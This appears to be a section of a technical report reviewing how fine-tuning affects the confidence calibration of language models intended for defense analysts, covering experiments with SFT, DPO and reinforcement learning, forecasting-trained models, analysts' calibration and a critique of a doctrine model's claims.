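Some military benchmarks also measure refusals. ARMOR 2025 scores both accuracy and refusal, and FitzGerald and colleagues say they are preparing tests of how often a model deflects a request. The concern is that a model will decline to discuss weapons or tactics because the request looks harmful, and defense users understandably want fewer such refusals. But a test that counts every non-answer as a refusal would also count "I don't have enough information to judge", and training a model to lower that count could remove the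 caution an analyst needs.

In at least one case, measuring calibration would have taken little extra work. The MilBench software already records token probabilities and displays them beside each question and result on its review screen. Ruiz and Sell recommend the screen for spotting strange outputs that may indicate faulty training data. They could also use the recorded probabilities to calculate an ECE. The main complication is that the scoring keeps only the five most likely tokens, so the probabilities of some answer options may be missing.

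Outsiders mostly can't measure calibration. The Army keeps the MilBench questions private so that developers can't train on them. EdgeRunner AI also withholds its tests, though US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Park and colleagues say that another benchmark, on the work of the US Joint Staff, is open only to eligible government and allied personnel. They plan to release SALUTE's models, data and code to approved researchers, which would make it the easiest of the three to test independently. For the others, the defense organizations that use the models are best placed to measure calibration.

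## When further fine-tuning restores calibration and when it worsens it

Further fine-tuning can restore most of the calibration a model lost in preference tuning, but it can also leave the model nearly certain of every answer. The best published restoration used a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on exam questions with known answers, in the same format as the test. Defense developers train on different material, and experiments closer to their methods give much less consistent results.

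### Repair with exam questions

Xiao and colleagues further fine-tuned four preference-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They pooled questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams), then used 3,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They prompted the models to reply with one letter and applied log loss to that letter alone. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, making five passes over the training questions at a low learning rate.

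They also tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions they had kept out of the training data. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after further fine-tuning.

| Model | Exam mixture, before | Exam mixture, after | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after | ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3) | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
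| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| Olmo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.023 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.042 | 0.099 |

Accuracy on the exam mixture rose by only one to four percentage points, so most of the improvement came from more realistic confidence. The training didn't noticeably harm the models' chat responses. GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's responses to the original's between 46% and 62% of the time.

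On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling worked as well as fine-tuning for the Tülu model and better for Vicuna. A buyer who only wanted better calibration on new questions would have benefited from the extra training with only two of the four models.

Xiao and colleagues give two different explanations for why further fine-tuning restored calibration. In the main text, they credit domain-specific knowledge, such as which substances rarely provoke antibodies. In the appendix, they say that this kind of training teaches the model "patterns rather than knowledge". The small change in accuracy fits the second explanation better, because it suggests that the model learned very little medicine. The model seems to have learned how often its choice of letter is right.

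This matters for defense because "domain-specific fine-tuning" could easily mean training on doctrine manuals. The experiment used questions that all had an answer key, and training adjusted the same letter probabilities that the test later measured. Training a model to continue paragraphs from a field manual, which has no answer key, gives the model no feedback on how often its own answers are wrong.

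### The cost of higher accuracy

Xiao and colleagues also tried training on the text of both the questions and the answers. This raised accuracy much further, so they added a penalty for calibration error to limit overconfidence. The results for the Tülu model show the trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In the last column, 100% would mean that the model was certain of every answer.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE as a share of error rate |
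|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 0.195 | 52% |
| Answer letter only | 64.1% | 0.024 | 7% |
| Question text and answer, with penalty | 83.4% | 0.090 | 54% |
| Question text and answer, no penalty | 89.6% | 0.088 | 85% |

They describe calibration without the penalty as poor, although its ECE is slightly lower than with the penalty. The description is still fair because, as the last column shows, the model without the penalty made fewer mistakes but was nearly certain of most of them. The penalty reduced that certainty but also lowered accuracy by six percentage points.

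The accuracy gains are hard to explain. The 3,000 training questions raised the Tülu model's accuracy on other questions by 21 to 27 points, but after training with the penalty it scored 80% on ARC-Challenge, the same as after answer-only training. If the model had really learned medicine and science, that should have helped at least a little on ARC-Challenge. Near-duplicate questions in the training and test sets would produce this pattern, though Xiao and colleagues don't report any.

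#### The "calibratable" threshold

To explain the trade-off, Xiao and colleagues define a threshold, $a^*$, as the accuracy of the most accurate model that has zero calibration error. They call a model "calibratable" if its accuracy is below $a^*$, because it could then reach zero error without becoming less accurate. A model above $a^*$ can't, by definition. They also prove that for any accuracy $a$, there is some model with

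$$\mathrm{ECE} \le 2\,|a^* - a|.$$

If the threshold were 60%, for example, a model with 50% accuracy could have an ECE of 0.20 or less. A badly trained model with the same accuracy could have a much higher ECE.

Nobody knows where the threshold lies for a given model, and Xiao and colleagues also leave open which training methods push a model past it. They infer from their results that preference-tuned models usually start below the threshold.

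The threshold may not be a hard limit. Suppose a model is right on 83% of four-option questions, and its output is rewritten so that it always gives its chosen letter a probability of 83%. Its accuracy stays the same and the ECE of its chosen answers falls to zero, although users can no longer tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. The threshold is more useful as a warning that training for higher accuracy can raise confidence faster than accuracy.

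### A less successful repetition

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the repair on the same four models in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, as a baseline for a new method. Four of the five researchers had worked on the original experiment. The team trained one set of models on exam questions and another on Alpaca, a general collection of 52,000 instructions and responses, then measured ECE on multiple-choice questions.

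| Model | Untreated | Trained on exam questions | Trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tülu 3) | 0.178 | 0.241 | 0.171 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.239 | 0.175 |
| Olmo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.237 | 0.181 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.245 | 0.204 |

Training on exam questions worsened calibration in three of the four models. In the original experiment it reduced ECE to 0.065 or less, but here it left every model near 0.24. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 in the original, so the models may have fitted the questions more closely and become overconfident. The setups also differed, including in batch size and the mixture of test questions. Even before this training, the models' ECEs differed between the two studies, at 0.142 and 0.058 for Vicuna. The original result is therefore a best case that depends on details of the training.

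The Alpaca results are more relevant to defense fine-tuning, because most of the responses are ordinary prose. All four models ended with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.20, regardless of their ECE before training. Calibration improved in the model that started with the worst calibration and worsened in the one that started with the best, as if training had replaced each model's calibration with one typical of the training recipe.

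The repair didn't carry over well between sets of free-text questions either. Jin and colleagues trained models on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers that agreed in meaning. Average ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.111, even though they chose the best setting for each model.

One new method adds an incentive to spread probability over more answers. Training on Alpaca with this method gave all four models a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions than the untreated versions. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and results for Mistral and Llama varied considerably between runs.

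### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data

The stage-by-stage results for Tülu 3 and Zephyr don't separate the effects of the data from those of the objective. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmarks, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with reinforcement learning, for 1,600 steps each. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was already a tuned model, and its training had ended with reinforcement learning.

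For classification questions, Xie and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". The last column of the table covers only the four classification benchmarks. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE as a share of error rate, classification |
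|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 91% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 96% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 95% |

SFT removed most of the calibration error and made low confidence a better sign of a mistake. After reinforcement learning or DPO, the model was almost always certain of its answers to the classification questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both methods mainly because the model made fewer mistakes.

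The abstract goes further, saying that reinforcement learning and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but neither raised ECE, and reinforcement learning left AUROC almost unchanged. DPO lowered average AUROC, but almost all of the decline came from one mathematics benchmark, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The rejected answer for every problem in that benchmark was an empty string, which is unusual for preference data. The results clearly show that SFT can correct a model's overconfidence, but they leave it unclear whether another round of reinforcement learning or DPO makes overconfidence worse, because the starting model had little room to become more confident.

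The DPO result is still informative because the preferred answers were the same ones used for SFT, and each was based on a known correct answer. In ordinary preference data, people may favor a confident answer that is false. DPO didn't restore calibration even without that problem, which supports the earlier argument that the objective itself contributes to overconfidence.

Two features of the SFT data probably helped. Xie and colleagues trained the model to judge a mix of its own correct and incorrect answers, so it saw examples of its mistakes. They also trained it on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems instead of the benchmark's solutions. Training on the benchmark's solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%. Defense developers train on answers that a different model wrote, so they may lose some of this benefit.

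Training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the repair would carry over to other subjects. Xie and colleagues recommend adding a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning. A defense developer who tried this would need training questions similar to those analysts ask.

### Training on facts the model does not know

A defense model has to learn facts missing from its starting model, such as a procedure in an equipment manual. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how learning new facts affects those a model has already learned. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model thousands of questions about people, places and works, using ten prompts and sampling many answers for each. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer.

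The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of facts. They got one set of results by stopping when performance on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and another by continuing for 50 passes.

| Facts in the training data | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts, stopped early | Accuracy on well-known facts, 50 passes |
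|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known to the model | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm while it had learned only a few of them. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts from mixed datasets, accuracy at the early stopping point hardly changed. After 50 passes, the model trained only on unknown facts got almost half of the well-known facts wrong.

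The experiment measured accuracy but not confidence, so the model could still be calibrated if its confidence fell along with its accuracy. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) suggests otherwise, reporting that a model makes overconfident wrong predictions as soon as it begins to acquire knowledge about particular individuals. Fine-tuning on new individuals also quickly damaged the model's knowledge of earlier ones, and mixing old facts into the new data only partly prevented this.

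#### Why familiar answers can also cause overconfidence

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, measured calibration directly and found that training on familiar questions harmed it more than training on unfamiliar ones. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six mixtures of OpenBookQA questions that the model could and couldn't already answer. ECE rose with the share of questions it could already answer, both on OpenBookQA and on two other tests.

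With known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. Average confidence eventually exceeded 85% for both right and wrong answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

This seems to contradict Gekhman and colleagues, but the tasks and the amount of training differed. OpenBookQA questions have four options and often require some reasoning, so a model may learn something general from questions it first gets wrong. A question about where the town of Benedict is only gives it a fact to memorize. Doctrine includes both material a model can reason about, such as why a commander keeps a reserve, and facts it has to memorize, such as the torque setting for a bolt.

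Log loss may explain both results, although neither group tested this. Log loss is lowest when a model's confidence matches its success rate on the training questions. Suppose a model would get 70% of new questions right. If it also gets 70% of the training questions right, training pushes its confidence toward 70%. If it already knows the training answers, or has memorized them after many passes, it gets nearly all of them right, and training pushes its confidence toward 100%. On new questions, that produces an overconfidence gap of about 0.30.

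Fine-tuning on verified answers in the right format may not restore calibration. Wang and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on each of five benchmarks and measured ECEs between 0.095 and 0.205 on new questions from the same benchmark. A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. These ECEs were 74% to 96% of the error rates, so the models were close to certain most of the time. The training sets were small, with 580 to 8,427 questions each.

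Removing familiar questions from the training data doesn't reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the right answer slightly below 100%, worked better when they applied it only to questions the model already knew. On OpenBookQA, this reduced ECE from 0.112 to 0.025 without lowering accuracy. Applying it to every question reduced accuracy because the model learned less from the unfamiliar ones.

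### Removing uncertain answers

Defense developers also decide which answers to leave out of the training data. None of these experiments isolated the effect of removing "I don't know" and other hedged answers, but the training objective suggests that the model would learn not to hedge. Log loss trains a model to use such phrases about as often as they appear in similar training examples, so if a filter removes all of them, the loss is lowest when the model never uses them.

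The damage would probably be greater for stated confidence than for token confidence, because a model with low token confidence can still give a definite answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday question. The useful fine-tuning examples are those whose uncertainty matches the model's mistakes, such as the marked mistakes in Xie and colleagues' data. Keeping every hedged answer wouldn't necessarily help, because a model that learns to hedge at random is no better calibrated.

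### Fine-tuned models in medicine and law

Most measurements of calibration after professional fine-tuning come from medicine, and the results are mixed. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. The medical model LLaVA-1.5-med-7B had an average ECE of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for Molmo-7B, a general model. The medical model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.49).

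SFT on medical data may have damaged calibration, as the study suggests, but the two models have different starting points, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of medical training.

*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found the opposite on short medical statements, with medical models better calibrated overall than general ones. Of the two medical models, MELLAMA-13B was close to perfect calibration, while MEDITRON-7B was overconfident when its confidence was between 40% and 80%. The general models included much smaller ones, such as Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, so this isn't a before-and-after test either.

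Professional fine-tuning doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, on two tests of medical jargon. The general model was more accurate on both. If a specialized model loses accuracy but its confidence doesn't change, its overconfidence gap grows by the same amount.

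Training for one narrow task has produced better calibration. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) trained small classifiers to detect inconsistencies in radiology reports. Those with at least six layers had ECEs of about 0.03, while the general Gemma and Llama models had large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Each classifier learned from labeled examples to give only one kind of answer. A defense chat model has to answer many kinds of questions, so this level of calibration would be much harder to reach.

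#### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also fine-tune how a model expresses confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on GPT-4.1-mini, a closed commercial model from OpenAI. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers fields including law and health, and from tests of school mathematics and trivia. Afterward, the model used a wider range of confidence values, and they matched its accuracy better.

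The improvement carried over to tests of medicine (MetaMedQA), law (LegalBench) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), none of which were in the training data, and accuracy stayed about the same. This is the most encouraging result for a buyer who can fine-tune a closed model only through its provider's service, because it required neither the base model nor examples from the specialist tests. The result covers stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether the model's token probabilities also improved.

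### What to expect from the three defense models

The calibration of TRACLM-v3, EdgeRunner 20B and Salute-LLM remains unmeasured, so the following predictions are inferences from their training recipes.

| Model | Expected change from its starting model | Expected ECE on the developer's multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v3 | More overconfident | Uncertain, up to about 0.30 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Could improve or worsen | No basis for an estimate |
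| Salute-LLM | More overconfident | About 0.07 to 0.11 |

None of the three recipes closely resembles a method that has restored calibration. Language models wrote and checked the training answers, which is less reliable than using an exam's answer key. The developers also didn't include the model's own mistakes, labeled as mistakes, to teach it when to be less confident.

The prediction for Salute-LLM has the strongest support because its training ended with DPO, and most of its preference data came from the Tülu 3 project. The Tülu model that Xiao and colleagues tested had an ECE equal to 52% to 55% of its error rate. Salute-LLM got 14% of its defense questions wrong, so the same ratio would give it an ECE of 0.07 to 0.08. If it resembles the official Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, where the ratio was 79%, its ECE would be about 0.11. Either figure might look acceptable in a report, but the ECE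 would probably be higher on questions that Salute-LLM found harder.

TRACLM-v3 started from a base model and had no preference tuning, so it avoided the stage that added the most confident errors in the Tülu series. SFT also added some of these errors there, and TRACLM's answers are long, definite and full of military terms. It should therefore be more overconfident than base Mistral-7B but less overconfident than a preference-tuned model trained on the same material.

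Ruiz and Sell trained TRACLM-v3 for three passes through the data, fewer than the 5 to 10 after which Gekhman and colleagues stopped early. But they wrote several question-answer pairs from each passage, so the model may have seen a fact more than three times. TRACLM-v3 got 30% of its Army exam questions wrong, which sets the upper figure in the table. The lower figure depends on how well the training preserved Mistral's original calibration, and there is little evidence on that.

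EdgeRunner 20B is the hardest to predict because it was fine-tuned from gpt-oss-20b, whose calibration error is unknown. SFT on carefully chosen answers repaired the calibration of Xie and colleagues' model, which, like gpt-oss-20b, had been through reinforcement learning. But EdgeRunner was trained on prose answers that are closer to the Alpaca data, which improved calibration in poorly calibrated models and worsened it in well-calibrated ones. If gpt-oss-20b was badly overconfident, the military training might have improved its calibration by accident.

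EdgeRunner's learning rate also matters, because a lower rate would preserve more of gpt-oss-20b's calibration, whether good or bad. EdgeRunner also reasons before it answers, and after reasoning it may assign near-certain probability to the words of its final answer, even if the reasoning was poor. Token confidence in the final answer could therefore be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, even if the military training did not harm calibration.

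## Whether calibration on doctrine carries over to intelligence judgments

Good calibration on doctrine questions gives little reason to expect good calibration on intelligence questions. The answer to a doctrine question is in a manual, but an intelligence question is about something an adversary is hiding or something that hasn't happened yet, and sometimes nobody ever learns the answer. Without calibration figures for the defense models, the comparison has to be based on what a model can learn from each kind of text and on forecasting models trained outside defense.

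### The same knowledge in two questions

The question "What equipment does a brigade bring forward before it attacks across a river?" has an answer in a field manual, bridging equipment. If a model answers many such questions with 90% confidence and gets nine in ten right, it is calibrated on doctrine.

Suppose an analyst tells the same model that a brigade has moved bridging equipment up to a border river, and asks whether the brigade will cross within 30 days. The manual describes what armies do before they cross. The analyst needs to know how often an army that brings up bridges goes on to cross, which can be very different from how often an army that crosses brings up bridges first. Suppose that of 100 brigades at a border river, 10 will cross, and 9 of those bring up bridges first. Of the 90 that won't cross, 18 also bring up bridges, for an exercise or a bluff. Of the 27 brigades with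 bridges, then, only 9, or 33%, will cross.

A model that has learned only the doctrinal pattern may answer "90%", which is 57 percentage points too high. More doctrine questions wouldn't reveal the error, and a temperature fitted on them wouldn't correct it, because the model's probabilities on those questions are already right. These figures are invented, but manuals do omit the two numbers the model would need, the share of brigades that attack and the share that only appear to be preparing.

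An answer about the future can usually be checked once the question's deadline passes, but an answer about a hidden fact, such as which brigade owns the vehicles in a photograph, may be checkable only if someone captures documents or opens an archive.

### What doctrine and intelligence reports teach

Doctrine is written as settled instruction for commanders and seldom records how often the advice worked. Continued pretraining on it can teach a model an army's vocabulary and procedures, which may well help the model understand a field report, but it gives the model no feedback on forecasts.

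Finished intelligence, meaning the reports that agencies send to policymakers, is full of phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain". Because the outcome comes later and rarely appears in the same document, log loss trains the model to predict which phrase the analyst wrote. If analysts write "likely" about events that happen 90% of the time, the model learns to do the same.

A model that perfectly imitates calibrated analysts can still be badly overconfident if it lacks their evidence. Suppose the model receives identical text about two equally common situations. In one, the analyst had also read an intercepted order and correctly wrote "90%". In the other, the analyst knew that no order existed and correctly wrote "10%". The model minimizes its log loss by writing each answer half the time. Whichever it writes, the event happens 50% of the time, so its stated confidence is off by 40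 points. Averaging many sampled replies would recover the correct 50%, but an analyst who reads one reply wouldn't see that. This follows from the training objective and is not an experimental result.

Finished intelligence reports may also omit numeric probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a Canadian government unit whose analysts attached numeric probabilities to 84% of their unconditional forecasts in internal versions of reports, but the finished reports did not include these numbers. The other 16% of forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague to translate into a number.

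Adding numerical probabilities to intelligence reports after they are written is unreliable. Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) had readers estimate the probabilities that reports implied, then compared the reports' accuracy with that of a prediction market, where people trade on the outcomes of events. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that the readers' estimates correlated strongly with their own forecasts. The readers may have partly read their own opinions into the reports, in which case a developer who labeled old reports this way would pass those opinions on to the model.

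### How well calibrated analysts are

If a model can at best copy analysts' calibration, its own calibration is limited by theirs. Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between March 2005 and December 2011. A typical forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then coded the outcomes.

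The analysts put 94% of the forecasts on the correct side of 50%, and their probabilities separated events that happened from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.94. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240.

The analysts erred mostly toward underconfidence, unlike tuned language models. Mandel and Barnes don't report an expected calibration error (ECE), but their other measures imply one between about 0.08 and 0.13. Underconfidence was greater on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to a norm of caution among analysts, who have to defend their judgments to managers and skeptical readers.

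A simple formula removed most of the error. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability $f$ with

$$t = \frac{f^{a}}{f^{a} + (1-f)^{a}}$$

and found that $a = 2.2$ worked best, which turns a forecast of 75% into 92%. The typical gap between probability and frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of about 0.45. The RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues repaired needed a temperature of 2.5, so the analysts' probabilities needed sharpening and the model's needed flattening. Mandel and Barnes chose $a$ on the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, and they advise other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

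#### Objections and a follow-up

In their reply, *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warn against generalizing from this result. Tetlock had earlier found political experts overconfident, but mostly on forecasts that often ran five years or more and for which they did not feel accountable. In the Canadian sample, 96% of forecasts covered less than a year. Over half earned a perfect or nearly perfect Brier score (0 or 0.01), which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The experts who rated the questions' difficulty did so after the events, when a surprising outcome may already have looked obvious.

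Tetlock and Mellers conclude that neither side has shown how well calibrated analysts typically are. Their research group won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The group's best teams achieved Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar periods. This makes the Canadian analysts' scores believable, but those scores may depend on short deadlines and accountability.

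*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same authors as the Canadian study, examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. Of these, 2,013 used verbal probabilities that the researchers could translate into numbers. These forecasts were again well calibrated but underconfident, and the analysis did not support the idea that easy topics explained most of the skill. Because the study covers strategic intelligence reports, it gives little evidence about a tactical analyst working with an hour's notice.

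Analysts' underconfidence may also come partly from their training. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies warn analysts about overconfidence and almost ignore underconfidence, which could make already cautious analysts even more underconfident. A model fine-tuned on their reports could learn the same underconfidence where it has the evidence the analysts had. Where it has less evidence, the same reports could make it overconfident, as the intercepted-order example shows.

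### Training on resolved forecasts

Several groups have trained models on questions whose outcomes are known, which supplies the feedback missing from doctrine and intelligence reports. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) report the clearest calibration figures in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an already tuned model. For each yes-or-no question from the prediction market Polymarket, the model received news headlines from before the forecast date and wrote a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score, so the training targeted the model's stated confidence.

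Training began with 10,000 real questions and later added 100,000 generated ones. The table shows results on 1,265 held-out questions. ReMax and modified GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, and the ReMax result combines seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with ReMax | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
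| OpenAI o1, no forecasting training | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training lowered the ECE by about a third. This improvement is useful but less certain than the Brier improvement, because the 95% interval for the ReMax model's ECE runs from 0.041 to 0.082 and Turtel and colleagues report significance tests only for the Brier scores. The market still scored better on both measures.

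#### How a good reward can still produce overconfidence

The Brier score favors honest probabilities, but the standard version of GRPO undid this. It samples several forecasts for each question, compares each one's reward with the group average, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Take an event with a 90% chance of happening and two sampled forecasts, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.01 and 0, so the 100% forecast wins by 0.01. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.81 and 1, and the 90% forecast wins by 0.19. On average, the honest forecast comes out ahead by

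$$0.1 \times 0.19 - 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.010.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation makes both wins the same size, so only the number of wins counts. The 100% forecast wins nine times out of ten.

The model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, with many at exactly 0% or 100%. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share fell to 7.9%. A defense buyer told that a developer used "a calibrated reward" would need to ask how the algorithm processed it.

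#### Open-ended questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For a question such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, the model gives a name and a probability.

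They compared three rewards. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model's Brier-based score was negative, worse than always stating zero confidence. With the Brier reward that Damani and colleagues used, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under this reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average when the model states 10% confidence, so the reward does little to encourage guessing. The third reward adds a separate point for a correct answer, which raises that average to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so stating confidence honestly still earns the highest average reward. With this third reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers and accuracy rose, while the Brier score was as good as with the Brier reward alone.

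Chandak and colleagues also found better calibration on SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, none of which involve forecasting. This is evidence that training on outcomes can carry over to questions with known answers. It doesn't show that training on known answers carries over to forecasts, as doctrine fine-tuning would have to. Transfer was limited even between forecasting formats, since training only on open-ended questions did not improve performance on yes-or-no Metaculus questions.

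#### Keeping the answers out

Forecasting experiments are easy to spoil, because a model that has read about an outcome can seem to predict it. Turtel and colleagues made every test forecast after the last question in the training set had resolved. They also used another model to find news items that revealed too much, and showed each training question only once, because repeated passes taught the model the outcomes.

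Chandak and colleagues retrieved articles only from a fixed news archive, with a cutoff one month before each question resolved. Their question-writing model included the answer in the text of over 40% of the selected questions, despite instructions not to. When they trained on questions without removing these leaks, the model's forecasts got worse, possibly because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

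A dataset like this also becomes less useful over time, since newer models have already been trained on the news it covers. *AlphaBet* (2026) therefore generates questions in the same style from later articles, with training outcomes from August 2025 to February 2026. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model that searches for its own evidence, using only questions that opened for forecasting and resolved after the starting model's release. It also drops questions on which the market price was below 10% or above 90%, which excludes many of the easy cases that worried Tetlock and Mellers. *FutureWorld* (2026) asks about events that haven't happened yet and gives the reward once they resolve.

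None of these sources closely resembles intelligence work. Chandak and colleagues note that prediction markets overrepresent US political news, and that Polymarket also focuses on cryptocurrency prices. Intelligence analysts often work from classified reports and face adversaries who are trying to mislead them, so better calibration on public questions may not fully carry over.

### The Strategic Doctrine Language Models claim

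In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) claim that their 70-billion-parameter model, GIPFEL-I, makes well-calibrated geopolitical forecasts. They report training it on doctrine, think-tank reports, campaign histories and declassified assessments, followed by SFT on campaign plans and RLHF on officers' preferences. They report a Brier score of 0.176 for the model on 127 historical cases, compared with 0.203 for human experts and 0.287 for GPT-4.

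The test cases date from 1945 to 2020, and the training text runs to 2026 and includes campaign histories of the same period, so the model could have read the outcomes of many of the cases. Data cleaning removed duplicates and poor scans but not accounts of the test cases. By the paper's figures, training processed about 2 trillion tokens from a collection of 2 billion, or roughly 1,000 passes, which would give the model many chances to memorize the outcomes.

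Imanov and colleagues call the cases "counterfactuals". If a case concerns a decision that nobody took, there is no real outcome to score the forecast against.

Imanov and colleagues also treat a Brier score below 0.25 as a sign of good calibration, but a forecaster can score in that range and still be seriously overconfident. For example, a forecaster who is always certain and right 80% of the time scores 0.20, with an overconfidence gap of 0.20. The paper includes a reliability diagram with ten bins, but its 127 cases leave an average of only about 13 per bin, and it doesn't report ECE.

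Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. GIPFEL-I's accuracy falls from 73.2% for forecasts 12 months ahead to 58.6% at 60 months, but the paper gives a single Brier score, 0.176, and doesn't specify which period it covers. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score can't be lower than half its error rate. The average error rate over the four periods tested is 34.7%, which sets a minimum of about 0.174, so a score of 0.176 across all four would mean that nearly every forecast was either certain or a coin toss. The score is more plausible if it covers only the 12-month forecasts. Three of the four accuracies also don't match any whole number of cases out of 127 (67.1% would be 85.2 cases). Averaging over several runs could explain this, but the paper doesn't describe any.

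Even if the results are correct, they show only a small benefit from doctrine. Removing the part of the network that enforces doctrinal consistency lowered 12-month accuracy from 73.2% to 72.4%, a difference of about one case. Imanov and colleagues report accuracy but no Brier score for this version or for the one without RLHF, so neither comparison shows whether calibration changed.

Imanov and colleagues describe their method but withhold the model weights and the classified training data, so nobody outside the project can settle these questions. Their result shouldn't count as evidence that doctrine training improves calibration until someone can test the model on events that happened after its training.

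### A corpus that could improve calibration

To improve calibration on intelligence questions, a developer would need records that connect evidence with outcomes. Each record would contain the reports available on a certain day, a question with a deadline, and what happened. For the brigade at the river, the record could contain all reporting up to March 3, the question of whether it would cross by April 2, and the answer "no". If a third of similar records end in "yes", log loss on the answer trains the model's probability of "yes" toward 33%, and so does a Brier reward for a stated probability. The training data could still include doctrine to help the model interpret the reports.

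The training examples need to include cases in which nothing happened. A developer who collected examples from histories of wars would include the 9 brigades that brought up bridges and then crossed, but miss most of the 18 that brought up bridges and didn't cross. The model would then learn that brigades that bring up bridges nearly always attack. To avoid this, an agency would have to record questions before it knew the answers and keep all of them.

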